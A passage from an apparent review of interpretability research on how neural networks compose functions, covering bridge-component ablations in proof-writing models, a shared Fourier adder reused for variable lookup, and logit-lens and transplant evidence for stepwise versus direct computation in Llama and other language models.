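Many bridge components seem idle. For AND-OR, the dense model with reinforcement learning had a bridge of 53,950 components, about two thirds of the model, and removing all of them changed nothing. The mask may have failed to discard unneeded components, or other components may be able to do the same work. In either case, a large bridge fraction does not mean the compound task needs a large bridge, which further weakens the association between bridge fractions and accuracy gains.

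### Are bridge components special?

Removing thousands of components might do damage whatever their role, so Sheng and Fu also compared equal numbers of bridge and non-bridge components, matched by type, layer and mask score. The matched sets are smaller than the full bridges because some kinds of bridge component had too few matches. In the sparse model with reinforcement learning, the matched sets contain between 2,914 and 5,959 components, or about 4% to 7% of the model.

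Non-bridge components mattered far more than bridge components. With the bridge subsets removed, the model still got 79% to 97% of compound proofs and at least 99.5% of atomic proofs right. Removing the non-bridge subsets reduced compound accuracy to between 0% and 8.5% and atomic accuracy to between 0% and 41%. The matching by mask score suggests that the non-bridge components also belonged to the compound circuit, in which case they lie in the union.

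This is good evidence that the compound and atomic proofs need many of the same components, but it does not show that AND-OR reuses the circuits for AND and OR-L in particular. All nine tasks involve reading a goal, finding the right hypothesis and writing a tactic that begins with "exact", and the removed components may handle these shared steps. One could test this by removing components that belong to the AND circuit but not to the others, and checking whether performance gets worse on AND-OR but not on NESTED-OR.

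To compare the two kinds of component on one scale, Sheng and Fu defined task selectivity S as the compound loss minus the average atomic loss:

$$S = D - \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}$$

Here D is the fall in accuracy on the compound task, and d₁ and d₂ are the falls on its two atomic tasks. Relative selectivity, R, is S for the bridge subset minus S for the non-bridge subset. A positive R is supposed to indicate that bridge components are more specific to the compound task than non-bridge components are. In the sparse model with reinforcement learning, R was between 12 and 17 points for the three tasks with the largest losses, near zero for AND-OR, and −11 for OR-AND.

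Some of the largest values of R don't reflect any effect of the bridge. For NESTED-OR in the dense model with reinforcement learning, R is +70, although removing the full bridge had no effect on that task. The model originally got only 30% of these proofs right. If removing non-bridge components brings every task to zero, the compound task loses 30 points and the atomic tasks lose about 100, so S is −70 for the non-bridge set and R is +70 even if the bridge does nothing. Sheng and Fu acknowledge that R can be positive when the bridge effect is small, and report the raw accuracies alongside R.

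### Running the union alone

To test whether the steps' circuits suffice, Sheng and Fu kept the union of a compound task's atomic circuits and ablated the rest. They compared this matched union with a mismatched one, made from atomic circuits that had little overlap with it, and with random sets of the same size and a similar distribution over layers. The measure was the share of "target predictions" that survived, averaged over the five compound tasks and three seeds:

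| Circuits used | Matched union | Mismatched union | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core circuits, dense model | 92.6% | 77.4% | 29.8% |
| Core circuits, 75%-sparse model | 92.0% | 72.2% | 33.2% |

The matched union also retained the most predictions with the other two kinds of circuit, at 86% to 96%, compared with 68% to 89% for the mismatched union and 9% to 13% for random sets.

Choosing the right steps clearly helps, but most of the advantage over random sets remains without it. With core circuits, the mismatched union provides 76% of that advantage in the dense model and 66% in the sparse one. Sheng and Fu attribute this to format cues shared by all the tasks. Any atomic circuit has to write "exact" and refer to a hypothesis, which are the easiest parts of a compound proof.

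The 92% retention figure almost certainly doesn't mean that the union alone completed 92% of the compound proofs, which would be close to sufficiency. In the sparse model with reinforcement learning, removing only the bridge left an average accuracy of about 61% on the five compound tasks. Keeping only the union removes the bridge and much else, so accuracy should be no higher than that. If this model is one of the three behind the 92.0% average, as seems likely, the other two would have to average above 100%.

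Retention is therefore probably a more lenient measure, such as the share of individual tokens that remain correct. If the union got 92% of tokens right and its errors were independent, it would complete only about 43% of ten-token proofs. Errors are rarely independent, so the true figure could be quite different. Sheng and Fu do not report exact match for the union alone, so the main question of how many whole compound proofs it can write remains open.

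### What the bridge might be doing

Some of the bridge components may handle brackets. The atomic tactics contain no brackets, but all five compound goals can require them. Atomic circuits don't need components that open and close brackets, so these would count as bridge components even if f and g were reused perfectly. Brackets can't be the whole explanation, though, because AND-OR proofs like the one above need them too, and the sparse supervised model did just as well on AND-OR without its bridge.

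Part of the bridge might also be the circuit for OR-R, which none of the unions includes. The compound examples in the paper all use Or.inl, but if some of the test examples require Or.inr, the components that produce it would count as a bridge even though an atomic task uses them. The dense models' scores are some evidence that such examples exist. The models got about 53% on the two tasks with one "or" between larger parts and about 30% on NESTED-OR, which is roughly what a model would get if it could prove only one of the two alternatives in the first case and one of the three in the second.

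The bridge might also route each part of the goal to the components that can handle it. In an AND proof, And.intro applies to the whole goal, but in an AND-OR proof the model has to choose a side first and then apply And.intro to the part inside the brackets. Sheng and Fu traced one AND-OR example through a path in which attention selects information at earlier positions and later MLPs raise the scores of Or.inl and And.intro. Attention components made up more of this path in the sparse model than in the dense model, as did components outside the atomic circuits. This example can illustrate routing, but one example isn't enough to show how common routing is.

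Pretrained language models have attention heads that seem to do similar work. *A Implies B* (2024) found heads in Gemma-2-9B that locate the rule relevant to a query and other heads that process the facts. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found "decision heads" in later layers that combine the information for choosing a rule and a premise. Several of those heads take part in more than one sub-task. Shared heads can therefore do the routing, and a model that works this way could have a small bridge and still compose well.

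Behavioural evidence also suggests that switching between operations is a separate skill. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained some language models on single insertions or deletions and others on sequences that mixed the two. The first group performed much like the untrained models as the number of switches grew, while the second improved on the sequences and did about as well on single operations. The experiment did not examine circuits, so it gives a reason to look for switching components but does not show that they exist.

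The bridge in Sheng and Fu's models does not provide a general ability to nest proofs. The curriculum models with reinforcement learning got 95.8% of proofs right on the narrow dataset but only 0.4% when the goals were nested more deeply. Accuracy also fell below 3% with changes to the distractors, the labels or the position of the goal. The models may have learned the five compound patterns as separate templates that share some parts but have their own bridge components.

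One could distinguish between these possibilities by copying the bridge activations from an AND-OR run into an AND run with the same hypotheses. If those activations carry the instruction to prove one side of an "or", the model should begin its answer with Or.inl even though the goal is only p ∧ q.

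## Variable assignment and addition: one module used in both tasks

Sheng and Fu's ablations suggest that simple and compound proofs need many of the same components, but they don't show that those components do the same computation in both. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of components being reused for the same computation. Exoo, Bietti and Sous trained a network small enough to trace through its weights. It adds numbers that are either stated directly in the input or assigned to variables there, and it uses the same adder in both cases.

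### The task and the network

A typical problem is `c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?`. There are 12 variables. Sums are modulo 59, so they wrap round to 0 after 58. The primitive task is to add two numbers that appear in the sum itself. In the compound task, one or both operands are variables, so the network has to look up a value (f) and then add (g).

Each input has 16 tokens. The plus sign comes before the operands, and random padding, shown here as dots, changes the positions of the assignments from one input to the next:

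```
·  c  1  ·  b  17  ·  ·  a  42  ·  ·  +  b  19  =
```

The network has to predict the next token, 36. It has two layers with one attention head each, and layer 2 also has an MLP of 512 neurons. Exoo and colleagues removed the MLP from layer 1 because the task did not need it. These dimensions imply about 280,000 weights.

The researchers withheld two kinds of problem from training. First, they removed about 30% of the 3,481 (59²) possible number pairs in every form. For example, if they withheld 1 + 3, they also withheld c + 3 with c = 1, and 1 + c with c = 3. Second, they kept certain variables out of one of the two positions in the sum. The trained network got over 98% of test problems right, whether the sum had no variables, one or two. It scored 99.4% on a test set of withheld number pairs and 99.6% on one of withheld variable positions.

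The total of 59² counts 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 as different pairs, and the paper doesn't mention withholding them together. If the researchers drew pairs independently, about 70% of the withheld pairs appeared in the training data in reverse order. A network could therefore get about 70% of the withheld sums right by memorising the training sums and ignoring order, but it would need a general method to reach 99.4%.

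### One sum, step by step

An attention head has two parts. Its QK matrix determines how strongly one position attends to another, and its OV matrix determines what the head copies from there. For the input above, the network finds b + 19 as follows:

1. In layer 1, each number in the assignments attends to the variable just before it. The position of 17 receives a transformed copy of b, written OV₁(b), which acts as a tag.
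2. Also in layer 1, the equals sign attends to the two operands, b and 19, so it too receives the tag OV₁(b).
3. In layer 2, the equals sign attends to the number with a matching tag, 17, and directly to the 19 in the sum. The head copies both to the equals sign as OV₂(17) + OV₂(19).
4. The MLP turns this vector into one that represents 36, and the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts it into scores for the possible answers.

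The tagging in step 1 depends on the QK matrix of layer 1, which makes numbers attend strongly to variables and gives higher scores to positions further to the right. A number can't attend to later tokens, so the nearest variable to its left gets the highest score. In step 3, the QK matrix of layer 2 gives its highest scores when the two tags come from the same variable.

These two steps are a modified form of an induction head, a common mechanism that completes a repeated pattern by predicting B after A B … A. In Exoo and colleagues' network, the head finds the number after b in the same way, but passes it to the adder instead of predicting it as the next token.

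### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had already found this adder in small transformers trained only on modular addition. These networks convert addition into rotation about a circle. Suppose the numbers 0 to 58 are evenly spaced around a circle, about 6.1° apart. Then 17 is at 103.7° and 19 is at 115.9°. Adding the angles gives 219.7°, which is the position of 36. Sums above 58 wrap around without a separate step. For 50 + 20, the angles add up to 427.1°, which is the same direction as 67.1°, the position of 11.

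A network can use several such circles, each with its own frequency k, the number of turns it takes to go through all 59 numbers. These periodic representations are called Fourier features. In theory, a neuron with frequency k should receive this input when the operands are n and m:

$$h_k(n,m) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{59}n + \alpha_k\right) + \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{59}m + \beta_k\right)$$

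Here α and β are constant shifts. The example neuron that Exoo and colleagues plot matches the formula almost perfectly at frequency 11.

Adding two cosines does not by itself add n and m. The neurons' nonlinearity has to combine them, and the simplified adder in the paper's theoretical section does this by squaring. It represents each number as a point on the unit circle in the complex plane, where multiplying two points adds their angles. With N = 59, the score for a candidate answer c is

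$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-2\pi i jc/N}\left(e^{2\pi i jn/N} + e^{2\pi i jm/N}\right)^2$$

Expanding the square gives one term at the angle for 2n, one at the angle for 2m, and two at the angle for n + m. Averaging over all frequencies cancels each term unless c matches it. For 17 and 19, the correct answer, 36, scores highest with 2, while 34 and 38 (twice each operand) score 1 and everything else scores 0. The trained network may not use this exact construction, but the construction shows how neurons with periodic inputs can produce a sum.

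### The same adder for numbers and variables

To test the adder alone, Exoo and colleagues took the raw embeddings of two numbers, a and b, and computed

$$W_U\big(\mathrm{MLP}_2(OV_2(a) + OV_2(b))\big)$$

This formula leaves out layer 1, all attention patterns and all information about positions. It gave the right answer for all but two of the 3,481 pairs (99.94%). The second layer's OV matrix, the MLP and the unembedding matrix are therefore enough to add almost any pair of these numbers, as long as they receive the right ones.

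They then checked whether the numbers reach the MLP in the same form in sums with variables as in plain sums, by comparing the vectors that enter the MLP at the equals sign. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Inputs that called for the same sum, such as b + 4 with b = 3 and plain 3 + 4, produced very similar vectors, while inputs that called for different sums did not. The vector entering the MLP also had a similarity close to 1 with OV₂(a) + OV₂(b), and the similarity was much lower when the researchers shuffled the operands.

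An MLP's output depends only on its input, so nearly identical inputs in the two tasks are strong evidence that the MLP does the same computation in both. Linear probes could decode the answer from the network's activations after the MLP but not before it, so the network does not seem to do the addition elsewhere.

The architecture favours sharing, since the network has only one MLP and always gives its answer at the equals sign. The network could still have used separate groups of neurons for direct sums and sums with variables, but the similarity results are evidence against that. A more direct test, which Exoo and colleagues do not report, would be to copy the MLP's input from a sum with variables into a direct sum and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

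### A shared interface

The adder takes operands in one format, OV₂ applied to each number. The token 17 has the same embedding in an assignment as in a sum, and the same attention head copies it in both cases, so the lookup puts 17 in the format the adder takes. Only the position the head attends to has to change, so the network doesn't need a second adder for variables.

This fits Csordás and colleagues' suggestion that their networks learned duplicate adders because routing was difficult. In Exoo and colleagues' transformer, the attention head does the routing.

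The formats match easily here because looking up a variable only retrieves an intermediate result, 17, that is already a token in the input. In a problem like (17 + 19) + 5, the first sum is not in the input. The MLP would produce it in a form suited to choosing an output token, and too late for the same adder to use it in that forward pass.

Exoo and colleagues did not train the network to look up a variable and just output its value, so there is no separate lookup circuit to compare with the compound one. Their results show that g is reused but do not show whether f is. If addition is the only primitive task, the lookup parts would count as bridge components, although they clearly carry out one of the steps.

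### Addition first, then lookup

The network learned to add first, in roughly the first 5,000 training steps, and by the end of that period it got all the direct sums right. The lookup had begun to form by then but did not yet work reliably. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, accuracy on sums with variables jumped, except for the withheld variable positions. Over the same steps, the equals sign began to attend to both operands in layer 1, and the tags in layer 2 began to match cleanly.

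Accuracy on the withheld positions improved only between steps 14,500 and 16,000. Until then, the network failed completely on two-variable sums with b on the right. In layer 1, the equals sign attended to b less than to other variables, so it did not retrieve b's number in layer 2. The adder was already working, so the failure came from the lookup. (The paper's description of the data says that b was withheld from the first position in the sum, but its account of training says the second.) Exoo and colleagues show that attention to b grew as accuracy rose, but they don't identify what caused the change. In a second training run, accuracy made the same jumps at different times, and the difficult case was k on the left.

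The network needed about a quarter of all number pairs in training, or roughly 870, to handle unseen pairs in direct sums. If the researchers drew ordered pairs at random, a quarter of them would cover about 44% of the sums, counting a + b and b + a as the same sum. Learning direct sums was not enough for the network to handle two-variable sums in general; it also needed to train on about one two-variable problem for every five direct sums. These thresholds apply after 30,000 training steps. Longer training might lower them, because networks trained on modular addition sometimes generalise long after they have memorised their training data.

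### Why training might connect the lookup to the adder

Exoo and colleagues also prove a theorem about how the lookup could form once the adder exists. They consider a simplified network in which layer 1 already tags numbers with their variables, a fixed MLP already adds, and layer 2 initially attends mainly to numbers in the operand positions. The training data consists of sums with one variable and a single assignment. The proof also assumes that all embeddings are perpendicular to one another, that the network's output scores start very small, and that the number of variables, V, is much smaller than both the modulus, N, and the input length, T.

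Under these conditions, one gradient step of a suitable size adds the following term to the QK matrix of layer 2:

$$\sum_{v} \Phi_1 e_v\,(\Phi_1 e_v + p_T)^{\top}$$

The vector e_v is the embedding of variable v, and Φ₁e_v is its tag, the counterpart of OV₁(v) in the trained network. The vector p_T encodes the position of the equals sign. For a sum with b in it, this term adds 2 to the attention score of a number tagged b and 1 to the score of a number tagged with any other variable. The equals sign therefore attends more to the number tagged b than to other numbers, even when the input has several assignments.

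The existing adder points the gradient in this direction. If the equals sign attends a little more to 17, the adder gives 36 a higher score, so the loss falls. Training therefore favours a lookup that delivers numbers in a format the adder can use. This plausibly explains the shared interface, at least when a network learns to add first.

The theorem does not strictly cover the network in the experiments. Its error term is of order

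$$V\left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{T} + T\alpha\right)$$

where α is the initial scale of the output scores. The real network has V = 12, N = 59 and T = 16, so this is about 0.95 even if α is negligible, and the entries in the lookup term are only about 1. The real network's attention in layer 1 also changed during the same jump as layer 2, while the theorem assumes that layer 1 is already in place. Nor does the theorem explain how the adder forms. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) examines that problem and points out that a network's ability to represent addition with Fourier features does not guarantee that training will find them.

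### How far the generalisation goes

All the detailed analysis comes from one run of a very small network, although Exoo and colleagues report that the attention patterns were the same in every run.

The network also always composes the same two functions in the same order. It generalises to new numbers and new variable positions, but the experiment doesn't test whether it can combine known functions in new ways. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sequences of two to six functions. Small transformers trained only on final answers scored close to zero on new sequences that were not equivalent to a function seen in training. Accuracy also fell as the functions' positions differed more from those in training. Using the same adder in two tasks evidently does not imply that a network can compose functions in general.

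### Editing a circuit for functions defined in the prompt

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) traces a different kind of composition in another small transformer and tests the account with targeted edits. An earlier version appeared at an ICLR 2025 workshop as *Circuit mechanism for compositional induction in transformer*. Each prompt defines its own functions by example. If A is red, B is blue, D is pink, and "B S D" gives pink blue pink, then S outputs the second argument, the first, and the second again. The answer to "A S B" is therefore blue red blue.

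The network does this using positions. Some attention heads link each colour in the example to the position of its symbol in "B S D", giving the positions third, first, third. Other heads link the colours to positions in the question, so red goes with the first position and blue with the third. An output head then matches the two sets of positions and produces the colours in order.

Tang and colleagues swapped the position information for A and B in the earliest head on the question's side. The output head's attention moved from red to blue, or the reverse, as their account predicted. Randomly shuffling the positions did not have this systematic effect. The accuracy of the final answers fell only from 94% to 76%, because other heads do similar work.

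The edits are a kind of causal test that *Assign and Add* lacks, but they address a different question. Linear probes on the network's activations could not identify which function a prompt defined. The network seems to have one general procedure for rearranging symbols rather than a separate circuit for each function, which it could combine with others. The procedure is also narrow, since accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the function symbol from the middle to the front, as in "S A B".

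### A shared adder in a pretrained model

Like toy networks, language models can reuse an adder across tasks. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found circular representations of numbers, and a similar method of adding with them, in three mid-sized language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) then showed that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same adder for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

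Feucht and colleagues ran the transplant test missing from *Assign and Add*. For each task, they trained a search to find the directions in the residual stream that carry the result, then copied the activations along those directions from one task to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February. Transplants from sums produced the expected answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks, and for months the success rate was comparable to Llama's normal accuracy. In the opposite direction, copying from the August question into a plain sum should produce 14. Transplants from months to sums gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never gave a month.

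Much of the shared adder consists of 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the same MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 include every neuron that matters for months and weekdays, and all but one of those that matter for hours.

Llama has to do more conversion than Exoo and colleagues' network, because it must put the month into the adder's format and then turn a sum such as 14 back into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not trace how Llama does the second conversion, but this step seems to cause many of its mistakes. Llama gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, yet when the researchers transplanted its activations from such questions into a plain sum, it gave the correct total (30 in this example) 63% of the time.

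## Composed functions in pretrained language models: stepwise and direct routes

Llama converts August to 8 before it adds 6, so at least one pretrained model computes an intermediate result that researchers can find and move. Models may not handle other compound tasks this way. On the stepwise route, a model computes f(x) and then applies g to it. On the direct route, it computes g(f(x)) from x without first computing f(x), so the circuit for f has no clear role in the compound task.

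### Solving both steps but not the composition

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found signs of both routes within the same models. They used 18 compound tasks, including these:

| f | g | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Translate into Spanish | bogus → authentic → auténtico |
| Film's director | Birth year | Cape Fear → Martin Scorsese → 1942 |
| Landmark's country | Capital | Taq-i Kisra → Iraq → Baghdad |
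| Add 100 | Double | 922 → 1022 → 2044 |
| Drop the last letter | Reverse | responsible → responsibl → lbisnopser |

Each prompt contained ten solved examples of the compound task, followed by a new x. The examples showed only x and the final answer, so the model had to infer the rule.

Khandelwal and Pavlick first measured the compositionality gap, which is how often a model fails at a composition when it can do both steps separately. For Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, the failure rate was between 20% and 100%, depending on the task. On a set of four tasks, it fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, and was 18% for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Much stronger models have since replaced these, but the results still show that a model can have working circuits for f and g and be unable to chain them.

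Some failures may have occurred because the models did not recognise the task. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", a gap remained, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

### Looking for the intermediate result

To see which route a model takes, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which takes the residual stream at earlier layers and converts it into token scores the way the model does at its final layer. The scores roughly show which words the stream represents at each layer. If "authentic" scores highly midway through computing "auténtico", the model has probably found the antonym before translating it.

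They measured the reciprocal rank of the intermediate result, which is 1 if it is the top-scoring token, 1/2 if it is second and 1/10 if it is tenth, and took the highest value over all layers. Where the steps also work in the other order, they counted that order's intermediate result too, so doubling 922 to 1844 and then adding 200 would qualify as stepwise. They analysed only examples where the model got both steps and the composition right, which left 12 tasks for the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

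In 82% of the examples, the intermediate result's reciprocal rank was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the result was usually either nearly invisible or very clear. Nearly all the antonym-to-Spanish examples looked stepwise, while nearly all the film-to-birth-year examples looked direct. When the task was to add 100 and double, the reciprocal ranks were spread across the range. Accuracy was only weakly related to the route (r² = 0.22). Intermediate results also appeared in many examples that the model got wrong, so computing f(x) isn't enough to get the right answer.

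In an appendix, Khandelwal and Pavlick test whether the model uses the values that the logit lens finds. They copied an activation from a run that translates one word's antonym into German into a run that translates another word's antonym into Spanish. If the activation carries the first word's antonym, the model should now favour the Spanish for that antonym, which is an answer to neither prompt. The score for this answer rose by 0.20 on average, so the activation carries some of the intermediate result. But the score for the German answer from the source run rose by 0.24, so the activation carries more than the antonym. The score for the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95, so copying the activation mostly disrupted the calculation.

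The film task, their clearest example of the direct route, was unsuitable for this experiment because the transplant requires two tasks with the same f and different g, and they asked only for directors' birth years.

### One vector from a film to a birth year

Khandelwal and Pavlick then asked why a model would take one route rather than the other. Their explanation involves the vectors a model uses for tokens at its input and output. In some cases, adding the same vector to every x might bring each x close to its answer. They call this shift a translation, as in geometry.

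For the film task, e is the average input vector of the tokens in a title, such as "Cape Fear", and u is the output vector of the first token of the answer, 1942. The shift v that fits best over 100 training films is the average difference between the two:

$$v = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}(u_i - e_i)$$

The quality of the fit is the cosine similarity between e + v and u for films outside the training set. Tasks with a better fit tended to have fainter intermediate results (r² = 0.65). The average r² over this model and four others was about the same. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that pretraining turns some compound functions into primitives, and that models use the stepwise route for the rest.

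Despite the correlation, the shift is unlikely to be the mechanism. The tokens "Cape" and "Fear" occur in many other phrases, so their average vector can hardly contain Scorsese's birth year, and v cannot supply it because v is the same for every film. Later layers must still retrieve the year. The fit could be good because the answers resemble one another. Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the first token of 1942 is "194", and most directors' birth years begin with one of about a dozen tokens. A shift towards those tokens would score well for any film. Spanish antonyms are spread across the vocabulary, so no single shift can come close to most of them. Shuffling which year is paired with which film before fitting v would show how much of the fit depends on matching each film to its own answer.

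The result also depends on the decoding method. When the researchers replaced the logit lens with a patchscope, which copies an activation into a second prompt and has the model decode it, the correlation fell to 0.30.

*Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a more uniformly stepwise pattern across 15 tasks and four models. For "fast" → "slow" → "Slow", the intermediate answer "slow" peaked in the middle layers, and "Slow" overtook it later. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference, because many of the 15 end by changing capitalization. An activation that represents "Slow" may well give "slow" a high score too, whatever route the model takes.

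Yang and colleagues' transplant experiments are more relevant to reuse. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations over 100 prompts for a compound task and inserted the average into example-free prompts for one of its steps. This recovered 66% of the accuracy that examples would have added. Since averaging removes most information about particular words, the activation must carry something like an instruction to perform the operation, in a form that also works when that step is the whole task. The transfer was often uneven, with 92% recovered for finding an antonym but 24% for capitalising. These figures are for the best layer in each case, which inflates them somewhat.

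### Three numbers, one position

In arithmetic, a model could compute A + B at the position of B and add C later. *All for One* combines two interventions to test this in Llama-3-8B (32 layers, numbered 0 to 31) on sums such as 42 + 20 − 15.

Context-aware mean ablation removes the information that tokens receive from one another in the early layers. At the end of those layers, it replaces the activation at 20 with the average over many problems that also have 20 as the second number but have different numbers elsewhere. The average preserves the fact that 20 is the second number in a three-number problem but removes information about the 42. Attention-based peeking restricts which earlier positions a token can attend to in a given layer. Every token can still attend to itself and to the start-of-text marker, because removing attention to the marker ruins performance for unrelated reasons.

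The researchers lengthened the first stage until performance collapsed, and then removed as much attention as they could from the rest. In the resulting subgraph, tokens learn nothing about the other numbers in layers 0 to 14. The last token attends to all of them in layers 15 and 16 and finishes the calculation alone. The table gives the full model's accuracy and the share of its correct answers that the subgraph also gets right:

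| Problem | Full model | Subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% |
| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% |

The near-perfect result for A + B + C shows that Llama doesn't need an intermediate result from an earlier position. If it needed to compute A + B at B's position, averaging over A would have destroyed the sum. The short transfer period also matters in the unmodified model. Blocking the last token's attention to earlier tokens in layer 15 alone lowered performance on every problem type, and doing so in layer 16 affected all but two. Only a few of the 64 attention heads in these layers are important, and three of them attend to the first, second and third number respectively.

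The researchers regard this as evidence against hopping between layers, in which a model solves one step in an earlier layer and passes the answer to a later layer for the next step. That conclusion is too broad, because the model has 15 more layers after the last token receives all three numbers, and it could use them to compute A + B and then add C. The researchers used the logit lens to look only for the final answer, so they would have missed the intermediate sum.

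A string of additions is also a weak test of stepwise computation, because it doesn't require an intermediate result. The simplified circular adder from the variable-assignment network adds two numbers by squaring the sum of their vectors. Cubing the sum of three vectors would add three numbers at once. The correct answer would score 6, and the next-highest answers would score 3.

The subgraph, which the researchers found using A + B + C, also solves most two-number problems. This suggests that primitive and compound arithmetic share a route for moving numbers to the last token. It is weaker evidence of shared calculation, because the subgraph keeps all the MLPs at that position. The shared route is also specific to bare arithmetic, since on word problems and Python code that require a single addition, the subgraph got less than 1% of the full model's correct answers right.

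### Intermediate values in mixed expressions

Mixed operations are a better test, since (2 + 3) × 4 is harder to solve in one step. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2-3B on 8,547 expressions with three single-digit numbers, each combining an addition or subtraction with a multiplication or division. For the 4,401 that the model got right, they used the logit lens to look for the intermediate value, such as 9 in 2 + 3 × 3.

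The intermediate value became the top-scoring token in 2,799 cases (63.6%), between layers 16 and 27. It always reached the top after an MLP rather than an attention block. This is compatible with the results for A + B + C if the model first moves the numbers to the last token and then computes the steps there.

The 63.6% may be too high, because some intermediate values would appear there for other reasons. In (2 + 3) × 1, the intermediate value, 5, is also the final answer. In 2 + 3 × 1, the intermediate value, 3, is also in the prompt. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues do not mention removing such cases. They also do not check how often an irrelevant value appears, such as the value of 2 + 3 when the problem is 2 + 3 × 3.

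They also trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations, and could read the intermediate value from almost the first layer. It would be surprising if the model had calculated it that early, so the probe may have computed the value from the inputs, as with b² in the circuit-probing experiments.

Findings about the early layers also depend on the ablation method. When Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues replaced the attention output of layer 0 with zeros, the model got 95.7% of the problems wrong. In *All for One*, the larger Llama did not need to exchange any problem-specific information in its first 15 layers. The models and problems differ, but replacing the output with zeros also removes general information, such as the fact that the prompt is an arithmetic problem. Within *All for One*, four cruder ways of isolating the tokens reduced the subgraph's performance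 to zero.

### Heads shared between relational tasks

The experiments so far look for intermediate results and reveal little about which components produce them. Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, traced the components in tasks that combine a lookup in the prompt with a second relation. A typical prompt states that John has an apple and Mary has a dog, and ends "So Mary has a kind of". The model has to find "dog" and then produce "animal". They call this generalised associative recall. They made 384 tasks by changing the relations, adding negation and asking for a yes or no instead of a completion, and GPT-4 averaged 71.5% on them.

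They used a gradient-based attribution method to trace circuits for eight of these tasks in Vicuna-33B, an open model with 60 layers. In the Mary example, certain late heads attend to "dog" and retrieve its category. Different heads perform this step when the second relation changes, so this part of the circuit is specific to g.

Two other groups of heads recur across tasks. The first compares the question with a proposed answer and signals whether the statement is true or false. Vicuna uses this group for yes/no questions and for completions, where it becomes active on the solved example in the prompt. The second group then carries signals from the solved example to the new question, for both positive and negated completions.

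Ni and colleagues tested these heads by forcing them to attend to the right tokens. Vicuna-33B's accuracy rose to nearly that of Llama-3-70B on positive completions and yes/no questions, and exceeded it on negated completions. Substituting a suitable attention pattern from another head in Vicuna also helped, but less. When the answer was yes, they then forced the "true" heads to act and switched off the "false" heads, and they did the reverse when it was no. Accuracy rose by 17%, 14% and 6% in Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters.

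These gains show that the heads influence the answers, but they don't measure what the models could do unaided, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide what to force. The reuse is also between compound tasks. Ni and colleagues tested whether models know that a papaya is a kind of fruit, but they didn't trace a circuit for that single step, so we can't tell whether that circuit includes the heads that retrieve "animal" from "dog".

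### Readable but unused, needed but unreadable

Both routes are hard to establish by decoding alone. A decodable f(x) may play no part in producing the answer, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes. A model may also use an f(x) that the decoder misses, a point *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes for linear probes. Several experiments from 2026 give clear examples.

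Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country where a given city is. From layer 12 onwards, the country was readable at the last token of the prompt with 92% to 100% accuracy. But replacing everything the model had stored there, in any of the layers tested up to layer 20, did not change the answer. At the city's name, replacing only the directions that represent the country with those of another country switched the answer to that country's capital in 79% of cases. So Qwen uses the intermediate result at the city's name, not at the last token, where studies of this kind often look.

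The same problem arises across layers. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe read a conversation partner's level of expertise best at layer 8, where changing that information did not affect the model's output. The order in which values become readable can also mislead. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that in factual chains of three or four steps, the final answer can become decodable before the intermediate ones, though they did not see this with two steps.

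Probes can also miss information that is present in a model's activations. Shalev Merin made sets of ten word problems that differ in a single digit, so any difference between the model's activations at the end of the prompt must come from that digit. By comparing activations within a set, a probe could identify the digit 79% to 88% of the time on average in three of the four models tested. An ordinary probe, which sees one problem at a time, was right 12% to 27% of the time, where chance is 10%. Even with 45,000 training questions, it reached at most 52%. Since ordinary probes often miss a digit copied from the prompt, their failure to find a computed value is weak evidence that the model didn't compute it.

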